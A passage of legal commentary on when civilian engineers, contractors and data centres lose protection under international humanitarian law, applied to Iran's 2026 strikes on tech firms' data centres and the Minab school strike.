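The activities in the middle column all belong to a specific military operation, while those in the right column build a general capacity to fight. Loading bombs onto an aircraft counts as direct participation even if the attack will not take place until the next day and the pilot will choose the target only in flight. A person can therefore take a direct part in an attack without knowing what it will hit.

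Whether a civilian who provides intelligence is taking a direct part in hostilities depends on the value of the information to a particular attack. The experts discussed a civilian woman who repeatedly looked into a building where troops were sheltering and indicated their position to the attackers. They thought she was taking a direct part because the attack depended on her reports, and they compared her role to that of a fire control system.

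Lawyers disagree about how much other intelligence work counts as direct participation. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* gives the example of gathering information on enemy operations by cyber means and passing it to one's own armed forces. Mačák considers this too broad. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocols lists gathering and transmitting military information as indirect participation. The French and German governments' statements on cyber operations refer more narrowly to tactical information for an attack. The narrower reading is more convincing, because armed forces collect far more information than they use in attacks.

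The experts generally agreed that workers in a munitions factory keep their protection, but were divided over people who build improvised bombs or missiles for armed groups. Some also doubted whether a scientist whose knowledge might decide a war, such as a nuclear weapons expert in the Second World War, should be immune from attack.

A software engineer can move between these categories in a day by writing general code in the morning and adjusting a target filter for that night's strikes in the afternoon. Since the Guidance applies to specific acts, each task needs its own assessment.

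### Contractors and the continuous combat function

Melzer applies the same criteria to contractors as to other civilians but calls for extra care because many of them work so close to the armed forces. A contractor who defends a military base against enemy troops takes a direct part in hostilities, while one who protects it from thieves does not. An outsider may be unable to tell which of these a contractor is doing. Contractors who keep their protection from direct attack can still die in a lawful attack on nearby soldiers or equipment.

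A contractor ceases to be a civilian if a state makes them part of its armed forces, either formally or by giving them a "continuous combat function". This is a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding acts of direct participation in hostilities.

Melzer uses the concept of continuous combat function chiefly for armed groups, which often have no uniforms or membership lists. A person whom such a group has recruited, trained and equipped to fight can have this function before committing any hostile act. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists do not have it, and neither do people who only make or maintain weapons outside specific operations.

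The enemy may attack a contractor who has a continuous combat function at any time, even when the contractor is asleep or off duty. Most of the experts thought that a contractor authorised by a state to take a direct part in hostilities became a member of its armed forces, even without formal enlistment. In a war between states, that membership could in principle give a captured contractor a combatant's immunity from prosecution. But the Guidance covers only the conduct of hostilities, and other rules determine the status of prisoners, so a contractor who relied on it to claim immunity would be taking a considerable risk.

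### The revolving door

Civilians who have no continuous combat function lose their protection only during each hostile act. That period includes preparation for the specific act and any journey to and from it that the act requires. A cyber attack requires no such journey, so a civilian loses protection only during the attack and the specific preparation for it. A civilian analyst who helped prepare one air strike would regain protection when that work ended and lose it again when work on the next one began.

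This alternation is known as the revolving door. Critics object that someone could fight every night and be safe from attack every day, while the soldiers on the other side would have no such protection. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court adopted a stricter rule for civilians who join a terrorist organisation and commit a chain of hostile acts with short rests in between. They lose their immunity for the whole chain, because the court regarded each rest as preparation for the next act.

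Melzer replies that the revolving door is "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law. It prevents attacks on people who pose no military threat at the time. Past participation is a poor guide to what a civilian will do next, and soldiers on an operation cannot reliably establish that a person has fought repeatedly and intends to do so again. Members of an organised armed group who have a continuous combat function do not benefit from the revolving door until they give up that function.

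This answer works well for people who fight only occasionally, but less well for a contractor who does the same targeting work every weekday. Either the contractor has a continuous combat function and the enemy may attack them at any time, or they lose protection during each shift and regain it afterward. The Guidance does not specify how many repeated acts amount to a continuous function.

An attacker who doubts whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities must presume that the civilian is not. The attacker needs less certainty than a criminal trial requires, and how much depends on the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would cause.

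Melzer also limits the force that may be used against people who have lost their protection. In one example, an unarmed civilian in a restaurant uses a radio or mobile phone to send targeting intelligence to an air force. That person is probably taking a direct part in hostilities, but if the opposing side firmly controls the area, its forces may be able to arrest them without extra risk. The Guidance holds that killing someone when there is manifestly no need for lethal force would defy basic notions of humanity. This section remained highly controversial among the experts, some of whom insisted that the law contains no duty to capture rather than kill. W. Hays Parks subtitled his 2010 article on it "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect".

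### How narrow the test should be

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, became one of the best-known critics of the Guidance. In *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010), he acknowledged that it made useful contributions but found "serious shortcomings with respect to both law and military common sense" in its criteria. In another article that year, he called the Guidance's reference to "one causal step" unfortunate.

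Schmitt had proposed a different test in a 2005 article on contractors and civilian employees, based on how critical the act is to the direct application of violence against the enemy. This makes military sense, since a commander who wants to prevent an attack will care more about a person the attack depends on than about a lookout who is easy to replace. Schmitt also argued that doubtful cases should count as direct participation, because a broad rule gives civilians a reason to stay away from the fighting.

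The tests can lead to different results for someone who assembles a homemade bomb in a workshop. Melzer regards this as indirect participation, because another person still has to plant and detonate the bomb. Under a test of criticality, the bomb-maker looks like a direct participant, since there could be no explosion without the bomb.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) takes a broader approach than the ICRC. Under the manual, taking part in hostilities includes conduct that effectively and substantially contributes to an adversary's ability to "conduct or sustain combat operations" (quoted in Krebsbach, 2017, *Totality of the Circumstances*). US military lawyers weigh several considerations rather than requiring every act to meet fixed criteria. These include the act's harm, connection to the hostilities, purpose and military significance, as well as whether armed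 forces have traditionally done such work and whether it involves decisions about the use of combat power. General support for the war effort, such as buying war bonds, does not count.

The manual is also broader on armed groups. It permits attacks on any member, even one who is not taking a direct part in hostilities, because the Department of Defense attributes the group's hostile intent to its members.

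Krebsbach, a US Marine Corps lawyer writing in a personal capacity, defends this approach on grounds of equal treatment. The enemy may attack an army's supply staff at any time, but under the Guidance people who do the same work for an armed group usually keep their protection from attack. He argues that this rewards fighters who hide among civilians. He would consider all the circumstances and treat people as combatants if their formal or continuous role in the group is one that a member of a state's armed forces would ordinarily hold. Other American writers favour a case-by-case approach because it gives commanders more flexibility in cyber operations.

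Melzer defends the narrower test first by pointing to the word "direct", which implies that some participation is indirect and does not remove a civilian's protection. If facilitating harm were enough, the whole war effort would qualify and large parts of the population would lose their protection. In response to the argument from equal treatment, he argues that uniforms and formal enlistment usually show who belongs to an army, while an armed group's supporters live among civilians and may have only loose or family ties to it. A broad definition of membership would therefore lead to more attacks on the wrong people. Melzer replied to four critiques in a 2010 article, "Keeping the Balance Between Military Necessity and Humanity".

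Schmitt's complaint about "one causal step" is fair. The rule about integral parts of an operation almost entirely determines the result in the drone example, and the phrase mainly risks confusing readers. But Melzer has the stronger argument about where the outer limit should be. Power companies, banks and food suppliers can all be critical to a war, and it is hard to see how a test based on sustaining combat would reliably exclude them. Krebsbach himself asks how broadly "sustain" could be read.

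The broad test also puts contractors at risk, especially on the side that relies on them most. American lawyers developed their arguments largely with insurgents in mind, but an enemy could use the same test to justify attacking civilian engineers who keep a US targeting system running.

The Guidance and the US manual disagree less in practice than the tone of the debate suggests. Under both, a civilian who relays targeting information to forces carrying out an attack takes a direct part in hostilities, and an ordinary munitions worker far from the fighting does not. The difference matters most for people between these two cases, such as those who maintain equipment during a campaign.

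The two sides have also moved closer on cases of doubt. The 2016 edition of the US manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. In 2023 the Department of Defense revised it to describe a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

### Digital work

In November 2025 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute of humanitarian and human rights law, published an analysis of how the criteria apply to civilians' digital activities. Greipl and colleagues, who wrote it, kept the three criteria but found several problems in applying them. Some experts they consulted worried that the threshold of harm might be too low online, where many minor acts could be said to affect military operations.

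The analysis of direct causation is close to the 2009 examples about intelligence. A civilian who sends exact coordinates of a specific military objective, as an integral part of a coordinated operation to attack it, may be taking a direct part in hostilities. The same may be true if the civilian's information is the main basis for an attack and is clearly linked to it in time. Simply using a phone near the fighting is not enough, since the person may be warning relatives or recording evidence of a crime. Installing an app that can report troop movements is not enough either, because the assessment depends on how the person uses it.

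Greipl and colleagues also say that technology company employees do not directly participate in hostilities when they share information about cyber threats to defend civilian objects, but might when they share it to defend a military objective. Mačák is more reluctant to count defensive work as direct participation. He rejects the view of a minority of the Tallinn experts that maintaining passive defences for military computer systems counts, because the same reasoning would make munitions workers direct participants.

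Belligerent nexus can also be unclear. Staff who protect a power company's network may not know whether the intruders are criminals or a party to the war.

The analysis compares malicious software to munitions. Employees do not take a direct part in hostilities by producing and selling such software, or by looking for previously unknown software flaws, even if their company shares the flaws with a party to the conflict.

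Some digital operations take effect long after a civilian has started them. There is general agreement that the civilian may lose protection when launching the operation. Many experts would limit the loss to the period when the civilian still controls the operation's deployment or effects.

None of these examples involves an engineer who adjusts targeting software during a bombing campaign. The munitions and coordinates examples suggest that developing and selling the software is indirect participation, but that preparing its output for a particular attack is direct. Adjustments that improve the system for all future strikes are harder to classify, although the Guidance's distinction between supporting specific operations and building general capacity favours treating them as indirect.

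States could remove some of this uncertainty. *From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to avoid, where feasible, involving civilians in activities close to hostilities. It recommends that governments that still intend to involve them integrate those civilians into their armed forces, or at least inform them of the risks and their legal obligations. An engineer who joined the armed forces could lawfully be targeted at any time, but in a war between states would normally gain combatant immunity and, if captured, prisoner-of-war status.

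## Iran's 2026 threat against technology companies and the status of their engineers

Until 2026, the status of civilian engineers under the rules on targeting was mostly a subject for expert meetings and military manuals. In March of that year, Iran attacked commercial data centres in the Gulf and then declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets. The rules on attack apply to people and objects rather than companies, so a Palantir engineer, a Palantir office and an Amazon server hall must be assessed separately.

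### The strikes and the declaration

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis by RUSI, a London defence think tank. Amazon's account in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) matches this. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Moffet and Travers write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) that this was probably the first direct military attack on a US hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run cloud computing on a vast scale.

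Iranian state television said that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces separate from the regular army, had attacked Amazon data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Michael Schmitt and Klonowska quote the statement in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the most detailed legal analysis of the strikes. Iran also argued that the US military had used the centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations, according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a guide to legal risks by lawyers at Mayer Brown.

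US and Israeli forces reportedly attacked data centres too, bombing at least two in Tehran on 5 March. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit one belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, according to Georgia Tech. The same day, the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed offices and cloud sites of Microsoft, Google, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle in Israel and the Gulf as new targets, Gizmodo reported.

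In a formal declaration on 31 March, the IRGC accused US technology and AI companies of being "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). It named eighteen companies, sixteen American and two Emirati, according to w.media's *Iran threatens US tech companies* (2026). They included Palantir, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Nvidia, but not Amazon. Quartz quotes the IRGC's threat that "for every assassination, an American company will be destroyed". The IRGC told employees to leave their workplaces and nearby residents to move at least a kilometre away. Attacks could begin at 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day.

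Within a day or so, an Iranian strike damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). The IRGC said it had carried out that attack and another on an Oracle data centre in Dubai (*IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, bne IntelliNews, 2026). The Emirati government rejected the Oracle claim.

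A ceasefire interrupted the fighting, but President Trump declared it over in July. On 21 July the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify this at the time (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*), but The New York Sun later reported supporting satellite images (*Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026)). By mid-September Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline. The company had also given up on recovering data held only in one of its three Emirati zones (Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

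Iran's reasons have varied. In July the IRGC said the Bahrain attack was a response to US strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes*, 2026). On 30 November Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened US-linked data centres again if the United States resumed its strikes, saying that attacking them could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026).

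Of the reasons given for the threat, only the centres' alleged support for military operations could make them military objectives. Neither economic harm to American households nor revenge for an assassination is a military advantage. States once had more room to defend an otherwise unlawful attack as a reprisal, meaning a measure to force an enemy to obey the law again. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians and civilian objects. Iran has not ratified it, and states dispute how far customary law contains the same ban, but even the older rules did not allow attacks made only for revenge.

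Iran's evacuation warning did not change anyone's legal status. An attacker must give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A payroll clerk who ignores the warning and goes to work is still a civilian, and the building is still a civilian object if the military does not use it.

### Five people on one night

Suppose a US headquarters on a Gulf base is using Maven to prepare the coming night's strikes on Iranian missile launchers. Five civilians are connected to the software in some way. The table applies the three criteria of the Red Cross guidance to each of them and adds the likely result under the broader American tests, which give more weight to an activity's importance to combat.

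| Person | Threshold of harm | Direct causation | Belligerent nexus | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field engineer adjusting target queries for the night's strikes | Met | Met | Met | Takes a direct part |
| Engineer restoring the system remotely during the operation | Met | Depends on what the repair serves | Met, unless unaware of the operation | Probably takes a direct part |
| Researcher who trained the detection model months earlier | Probably met | Not met | Arguable | Arguably took a direct part during the work |
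| Employee of the model provider, working on the general model | Doubtful | Not met | Not met | Probably does not |
| Office worker in the integrator's payroll department | Not met | Not met | Not met | Does not |

The field engineer changes a query so that it finds launchers hidden under bridges, and the targeting staff build that night's target list from the results. The guidance treats identifying targets for a particular operation as an integral part of an attack, even though an officer approves each strike and the staff might have found the launchers another way. Iran could lawfully attack the engineer during this work, including any preparation specific to it, but not at home the following weekend. If the engineer had only explained to an officer how to resize a map window, there would be little reason to call that direct participation in hostilities.

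A second engineer, working from Denver, restores the drone feed after it fails. The engineer's distance is irrelevant, as it is for drone pilots, but the purpose of the repair matters more. If the engineer restores the feed because aircraft are waiting for the launchers' positions, the repair is part of that attack, much like loading bombs for a mission. If the engineer restarts a service that hundreds of users rely on for tasks such as maps and fuel planning, the repair maintains general capacity, and the narrower test would probably leave the engineer protected. A broader test would hardly distinguish between the two repairs, because the operation needs the feed either way.

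The Denver engineer may also know very little, since a fault ticket might list only a server name and a priority level. Complete ignorance would preserve the engineer's protection, but someone who knows that the customer is a headquarters at war would have trouble claiming ignorance. An enemy has almost no way to know what the ticket contained, which is one more reason to require good evidence before an attack.

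Under the narrower test, the researcher is clearly not a direct participant, because research and design build capacity and the researcher did not design the model for this operation. Schmitt's approach could produce a different result. Writing about Israel's attacks on Iranian nuclear scientists in its 2025 operation Rising Lion, Schmitt argued that an activity's significance to military operations is central to causation, and that such scientists may qualify as direct participants. Völkerrechtsblog contrasts this with the majority view, under which scientists keep their protection unless they are integrated into a specific operation. An adversary could extend Schmitt's argument to the few specialists who can make a detection model work in a new theatre.

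In March, Iran could not lawfully have attacked a researcher who had finished the work in autumn and moved to another project, whichever test applied. A researcher who retrains the model every week on new footage from Iran is a harder case. Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive adversary may say that refining models that identify military targets is direct participation in hostilities. The Red Cross criteria weigh against that view if the retraining improves all later detections, but the argument for direct participation is stronger if staff need the new version to find one type of launcher before a planned attack.

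The model provider's employee works on a general product. Someone who makes Claude better at summarising long documents has not designed that work to harm Iran, although Maven's users may benefit. But an employee whom the provider sends to the headquarters to write prompts that rank the night's targets is doing the field engineer's job, and has the same legal status despite having a different employer. Staff who maintain the provider's military version without working on specific operations fall between these two cases, and the US manual's reference to helping a party "sustain combat operations" could cover them.

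No serious version of the test covers payroll workers, although the IRGC threatened workplaces without distinguishing them from field engineers. Under the law, payroll workers' main risk is being near someone or something that Iran may lawfully attack.

This section assumes that all five are in the United States or another country at war with Iran. If the Denver engineer worked from Dublin, an attack would have to comply with IHL and would also be a use of force against Ireland, which Iran could justify only through Security Council authorisation or self-defence. States disagree about whether an individual's acts could ever support a claim of self-defence.

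### Can a whole campaign count as one operation?

Whether the field engineer was taking a direct part in hostilities depended on a link between the engineer's work and one night's strikes. Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, a doctoral candidate at Newcastle University, argued on Völkerrechtsblog in July 2026 that a looser link can be enough. On this argument, a Palantir engineer who helps operate Maven in the continuing campaign against Iran may be taking a direct part without knowing which strikes will follow or when.

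The guidance requires that an act be an integral part of a "concrete and coordinated tactical operation". Keskin Kalyon asks whether this means only an individual strike or can also mean a specific operation connected to the conflict, and prefers the second reading because it adapts better to new technology. The main support is Melzer's example of a trainer who prepares people for a predetermined hostile act, and who takes a direct part even without knowing exactly when or where the act will happen. An engineer who operates Maven could likewise be preparing a predetermined operation, "namely the ongoing US targeting campaign".

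This argument has some merit. Recommendation software runs continuously, and one change to a ranking rule may affect hundreds of attacks. It would be strange if an engineer lost protection by adjusting a query for one launcher but kept it by adjusting the queries for every launcher in western Iran. The guidance's example of ground crews loading bombs also shows that ignorance of the target cannot be decisive.

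But the trainer and the ground crew both prepare a hostile act that someone has already planned. A campaign of thousands of strikes over many weeks is different, and "tactical" is an odd word for it. If the whole campaign is the operation, then people who repair trucks, ship ammunition or forecast the weather for it are also integral to it, and the guidance's distinction between specific operations and general capacity would mean little.

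The time limit would also offer less protection, because a campaign may last for months. An engineer who could be attacked throughout would in practice have the status of a fighter with a continuous combat function, even though no one had shown that the armed forces had taken the engineer into their ranks.

Keskin Kalyon sees the danger of a broad rule and keeps most of Palantir's staff outside it, including engineers who work on general AI infrastructure, data scientists who specialise in general intelligence, and human resources staff. The article's conclusion is also narrower than the campaign argument, because it removes protection from people who use systems such as Maven to provide real-time tactical intelligence for concrete operations. Its suggestion that personnel in units focused on Iranian people, objects or territory may also lose protection is more troubling, because people in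 the same unit have different tasks. Keskin Kalyon acknowledges that Palantir's internal structure is not fully public, so an Iranian commander would have to guess what people do from the name of their department.

A daily or nightly set of planned attacks is a more workable unit than the single strike or the campaign. It would cover an engineer whose adjustments feed that night's list, even if nobody has yet chosen the individual targets, but not someone who spends the month making the software faster. This reading stays close to the bomb-loading example and takes account of how targeting software works, though no court has adopted it.

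### Data centres and offices

The three criteria apply only to people. Company property falls under the two conditions for military objectives, effective contribution and definite advantage. According to Just Security, these conditions applied to the Amazon attacks as customary law, because Iran's bombardment had started an international armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain.

Schmitt and Klonowska consider the first condition fairly easy to meet. A data centre contributes effectively to military action if it processes military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI, but not if it only stores personnel records of civilian park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers. Amazon shares a large Pentagon cloud contract with Microsoft, Google and Oracle, but the contract doesn't show how a particular building in the Emirates is used. The attacker needs evidence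 of that building's present or planned use.

The second condition excludes speculative gains. Bombing a data centre because someone trained a military model there a year ago would not meet it if the model now runs elsewhere. Schmitt and Klonowska think that an attack still yields a definite advantage when other centres hold copies of the military data. But they think the advantage is smaller, which counts against the attack under proportionality. That seems right if switching to a backup would delay the enemy, but if the backup takes over within seconds, the advantage is hard to call definite.

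Little public evidence supports Iran's case on the March strikes. US rules generally require cloud companies to keep the Pentagon's data inside the United States or on its own premises, unless an official authorises otherwise. AI processing is a more plausible use of data centres in the Gulf, because distance slows time-sensitive work and armed forces want computing power near the fighting. Reports that the US military was still using Claude, together with Anthropic's reliance on Amazon's cloud, make some Amazon involvement likely, but not necessarily in the Gulf. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept (2026) that legality depends on "the specific facility, at the specific moment". Microsoft, for instance, does its classified work for the Pentagon separately from its civilian services.

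Iran's first explanation weakens its position, because a commander must establish an object's military role before attacking it and cannot bomb a data centre to find out. The prevailing rule is to treat an object as civilian when its status is in doubt. Just Security leaves open how much doubt Iran had, but concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the centres had no military use and were not almost certain to acquire one.

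If a data centre has a military use, the law treats the whole building as a military objective. For example, one server hall might run the model that ranks targets, while the other halls serve banks and a hospital, and twelve technicians are on shift. There are two views on how to weigh the civilian servers.

The United States and Israel hold that damage to civilian servers in the same indivisible building as a military hall does not count in the proportionality assessment. The ICRC supports the view that it does count, in which case the attacker must also consider a less destructive method, such as a cyber operation against the military hall. The American view gives the United States more freedom to bomb infrastructure abroad, but it also makes an Iranian attack on Amazon's buildings easier to justify.

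Under both views, the twelve technicians remain civilians while they replace disks and watch the cooling system, and the attacker must weigh their likely deaths against the expected advantage. Choosing to work in a military objective does not amount to consent. The 2015 edition of the US manual treated civilian workers at such sites more harshly, but the Department of Defense softened that position the following year. An engineer in the building who is adjusting queries for that night's strikes would be a lawful target in their own right, so harm to the engineer would not count as civilian harm.

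Harm outside the building also counts if the attacker can foresee it, such as the deaths of patients when a hospital loses its systems. Being unable to check a bank balance does not count, but it is unsettled whether a loss of service can count without physical harm. Operators keep their customers' identities secret to protect them from hackers, so an attacker may know very little about whose data a centre holds. This makes it harder to foresee how bombing the centre would affect those customers.

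The same test applies to offices. Palantir's sales office in a Gulf city is a civilian object even if the company earns most of its local income from armies. A room from which its staff run queries for attacks could be a military objective, but an attacker would then have to count colleagues in the next room as civilians when assessing proportionality. Nothing in Tasnim's list of corporate offices suggested that anyone had made this distinction.

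States that use commercial clouds must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. This could mean keeping military work out of commercial data centres, running it in separate modules, or at least not mixing it with hospital data. South Korea built a dedicated defence data centre, while Israel argues that commercial clouds offer computing power that state facilities cannot match. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), asks whether precautions require strict physical separation, and whether states or the technology provider should take them. The digital rights group SMEX argues that data centres should not be lawful targets, but this is a proposal, not current law.

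Hickey and colleagues suggest that companies publicise the civilian nature of their sites, label or separate military workloads, and tell employees how their public statements might look to an enemy. They concede that many companies cannot yet physically separate military from civilian workloads. Labels would help an Iranian commander distinguish the two only if they were public, but public labels would also provide a list of targets.

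### Capture and prosecution

Different rules apply if Iranian forces capture a field engineer on a Gulf base. In an international armed conflict, the Third Geneva Convention of 1949 gives prisoner-of-war status to people who accompany the armed forces without belonging to them. Its examples include supply contractors, war correspondents and civilian members of aircraft crews. The armed forces must have authorised these people to accompany them, and should issue them identity cards as proof.

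A captor must treat prisoners of war humanely and send them home after active hostilities end. Prisoners have to tell an interrogator little more than their name, rank, date of birth and serial number. If it is unclear whether someone who has committed a belligerent act qualifies as a prisoner of war, the captor must treat them as one until a competent tribunal decides.

This status does not give the engineer a combatant's immunity, so Iran could still bring charges under its own law. Lawyers disagree about whether an accompanying civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities keeps prisoner-of-war status. If the engineer keeps it, the trial must follow the convention's safeguards. One of them bars any execution until at least six months after the state that protects the prisoner's interests receives notice of the sentence.

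The Denver engineer does not accompany the armed forces in this sense and would have no identity card. If Iran detained the engineer, for instance on a trip to the region, the Fourth Geneva Convention on civilians would usually apply. It allows Iran to intern civilians for compelling security reasons and to prosecute them if they get a fair trial. Iran could also seek extradition from a third country, though few of the countries that American engineers visit would be likely to grant it.

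Accusations that contractors are mercenaries rarely survive a reading of Additional Protocol I. Its definition has six conditions, and a person must meet all of them:

- Someone recruited the person specially to fight in the armed conflict.
- The person does in fact take a direct part in hostilities.
- The main motive is private gain, with a promise of pay substantially above that of comparable soldiers.
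- The person does not hold the nationality of any party to the conflict and does not reside in territory that a party controls.
- The person does not belong to the armed forces of a party.
- No state outside the conflict has sent the person on official duty as a member of its armed forces.

An American who works for the US military in a war against Iran is not a mercenary, because the definition excludes nationals of a party to the conflict. Most engineers would also fall outside the definition because their employer hired them to install software, not to fight. Mercenaries have no right to combatant or prisoner-of-war status, so a captor has a reason to apply the label too broadly.

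### Executives in the Army Reserve

A government can give a technologist combatant immunity by making them a member of its armed forces. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab and formerly OpenAI's research chief. The Army said they would advise it part-time on technology.

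While on duty, the four are members of the armed forces, so the enemy may lawfully attack them even if they are only giving a talk about recruitment. Their status off duty is less certain. Under the Red Cross guidance, a reservist who leaves active duty and returns to civilian life regains civilian protection. That rule is easy to apply to someone who serves for two weeks and then goes home, but harder to apply to an executive who may advise the Army in the morning and run a company that supplies it in the afternoon.

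The commissions do not change the legal status of anyone else at Palantir, Meta or OpenAI. They may still increase the danger to colleagues, because an enemy who believes that an officer is on duty in a company building could treat that officer as a lawful target there, subject to proportionality. The IRGC's 2026 list included Palantir and Meta. Iran could cite the commissions as evidence that the companies and the Army had merged, but the commissions would support an attack on four people at most.

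Commissioning the field engineers who adjust queries during operations would make more legal sense than commissioning executives who give strategic advice. The engineers run the risks of direct participation in hostilities without combatant immunity, while the executives would usually keep their civilian protection if they were not commissioned.

### Company staff in Ukraine

Companies had worked close to targeting before the war with Iran. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Reuters in February 2023 that the company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine", the kind of remark that an enemy would quote. TIME reported a year later that more than half a dozen Ukrainian agencies were using Palantir's products. These accounts show that the software mattered to Ukrainian targeting, but not what any particular employee did for any particular strike, so they are not enough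 to place Palantir's staff in the five-person table.

In October 2022, a Russian diplomat made a threat similar to Iran's, telling a UN committee that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets for retaliation. As with Iran's declaration, a satellite's use, not the announcement, determined whether it was a military objective.

The mercenary rule comes closest to applying in Ukraine. Both Russia and Ukraine are parties to Additional Protocol I. An American engineer who visits Kyiv to work on targeting software is not a national of either side, may not be a resident of Ukraine and probably earns far more than a Ukrainian soldier. The rule still excludes most such engineers because nobody recruited them to fight and many of them never take a direct part in hostilities.

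A captor may disregard the treaty's definition of a mercenary. In June 2022 a court in Russian-controlled Donetsk sentenced two Britons and a Moroccan to death on charges that included acting as mercenaries, although all three had been serving in Ukraine's armed forces and the treaty expressly excludes members of a party's armed forces. They were released in a prisoner exchange that September.

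## The Minab school strike: the responsibility of the state and its commanders

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. NPR reported in March that a preliminary US military assessment had found American forces at fault. Nobody has produced evidence that the school had a military use, so the dispute is about what the United States owes for the strike and whether anyone in its chain of command committed a crime.

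### The morning of the strike

The school stood on land that had once belonged to an IRGC naval base. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) cites satellite images that show a wall going up between the school and the base from February to September 2016. A Washington Post story, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), dates the wall to 2015 and reports a play area on the site by 2017. The Associated Press (AP) investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that some pupils were the children of IRGC officers and others came from local families.

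Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Teachers in Minab phoned parents to collect their children early, so some parents were at the school when the missiles hit, at around 10:45 according to the provincial governor. Abdollah Karyanipak, a municipal worker whose sons, aged seven and eight, both died, told the Post that he was waiting for them at the front door when he heard three or four explosions.

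Video from the same day shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base, and the United States is the only party to the war known to use Tomahawks, as Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out. The number of missiles that hit the school is less certain. UN investigators found two hits a short time apart, the second on the upper floor, where children had moved, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Just Security describes three hits, the second on a prayer room where the principal had gathered pupils. The number matters legally if someone could have reconsidered after the first hit, because an attacker must suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. If all the missiles were already in flight, there was probably no chance to do so.

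Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The most careful count comes from Airwars (2026), which spent months matching names to identities in public sources. Most of the others come from Iranian officials or state media, and Iran's internet shutdown and restrictions on foreign journalists made them hard to check. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) gives the highest figure from state media, and *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) gives the UN investigators' estimate.

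| Origin of the count | Reported by | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | Global Issues | More than 150 | About 120 |
| Minab prosecutor | Shalev | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | The Philadelphia Inquirer (AP) | 157 to 168 | 123 of the 157 identified |
| News report, March | NPR | At least 165 | "Many" |
| Iranian state media | The Philadelphia Inquirer (AP) | 168 | Most |
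| Iranian state media | The Philadelphia Inquirer (Post) | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Iranian state media | Cohen | 182 | 168 |

The last row probably reflects a confusion between 168 dead and 168 dead children, since no other count has nearly so many children.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains a database of thousands of potential targets. Each site has a number and an office that must keep its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the office responsible for Minab was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which ran the war. The entry still showed the school as part of the naval base. According to the New York Times' account of the preliminary inquiry, which Kumar cites, Central Command officers used this outdated information to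 create the strike coordinates. In March, insiders were unsure what the planners had thought they were attacking. One told the Post that the record listed the building as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had criticised the system in 2020.

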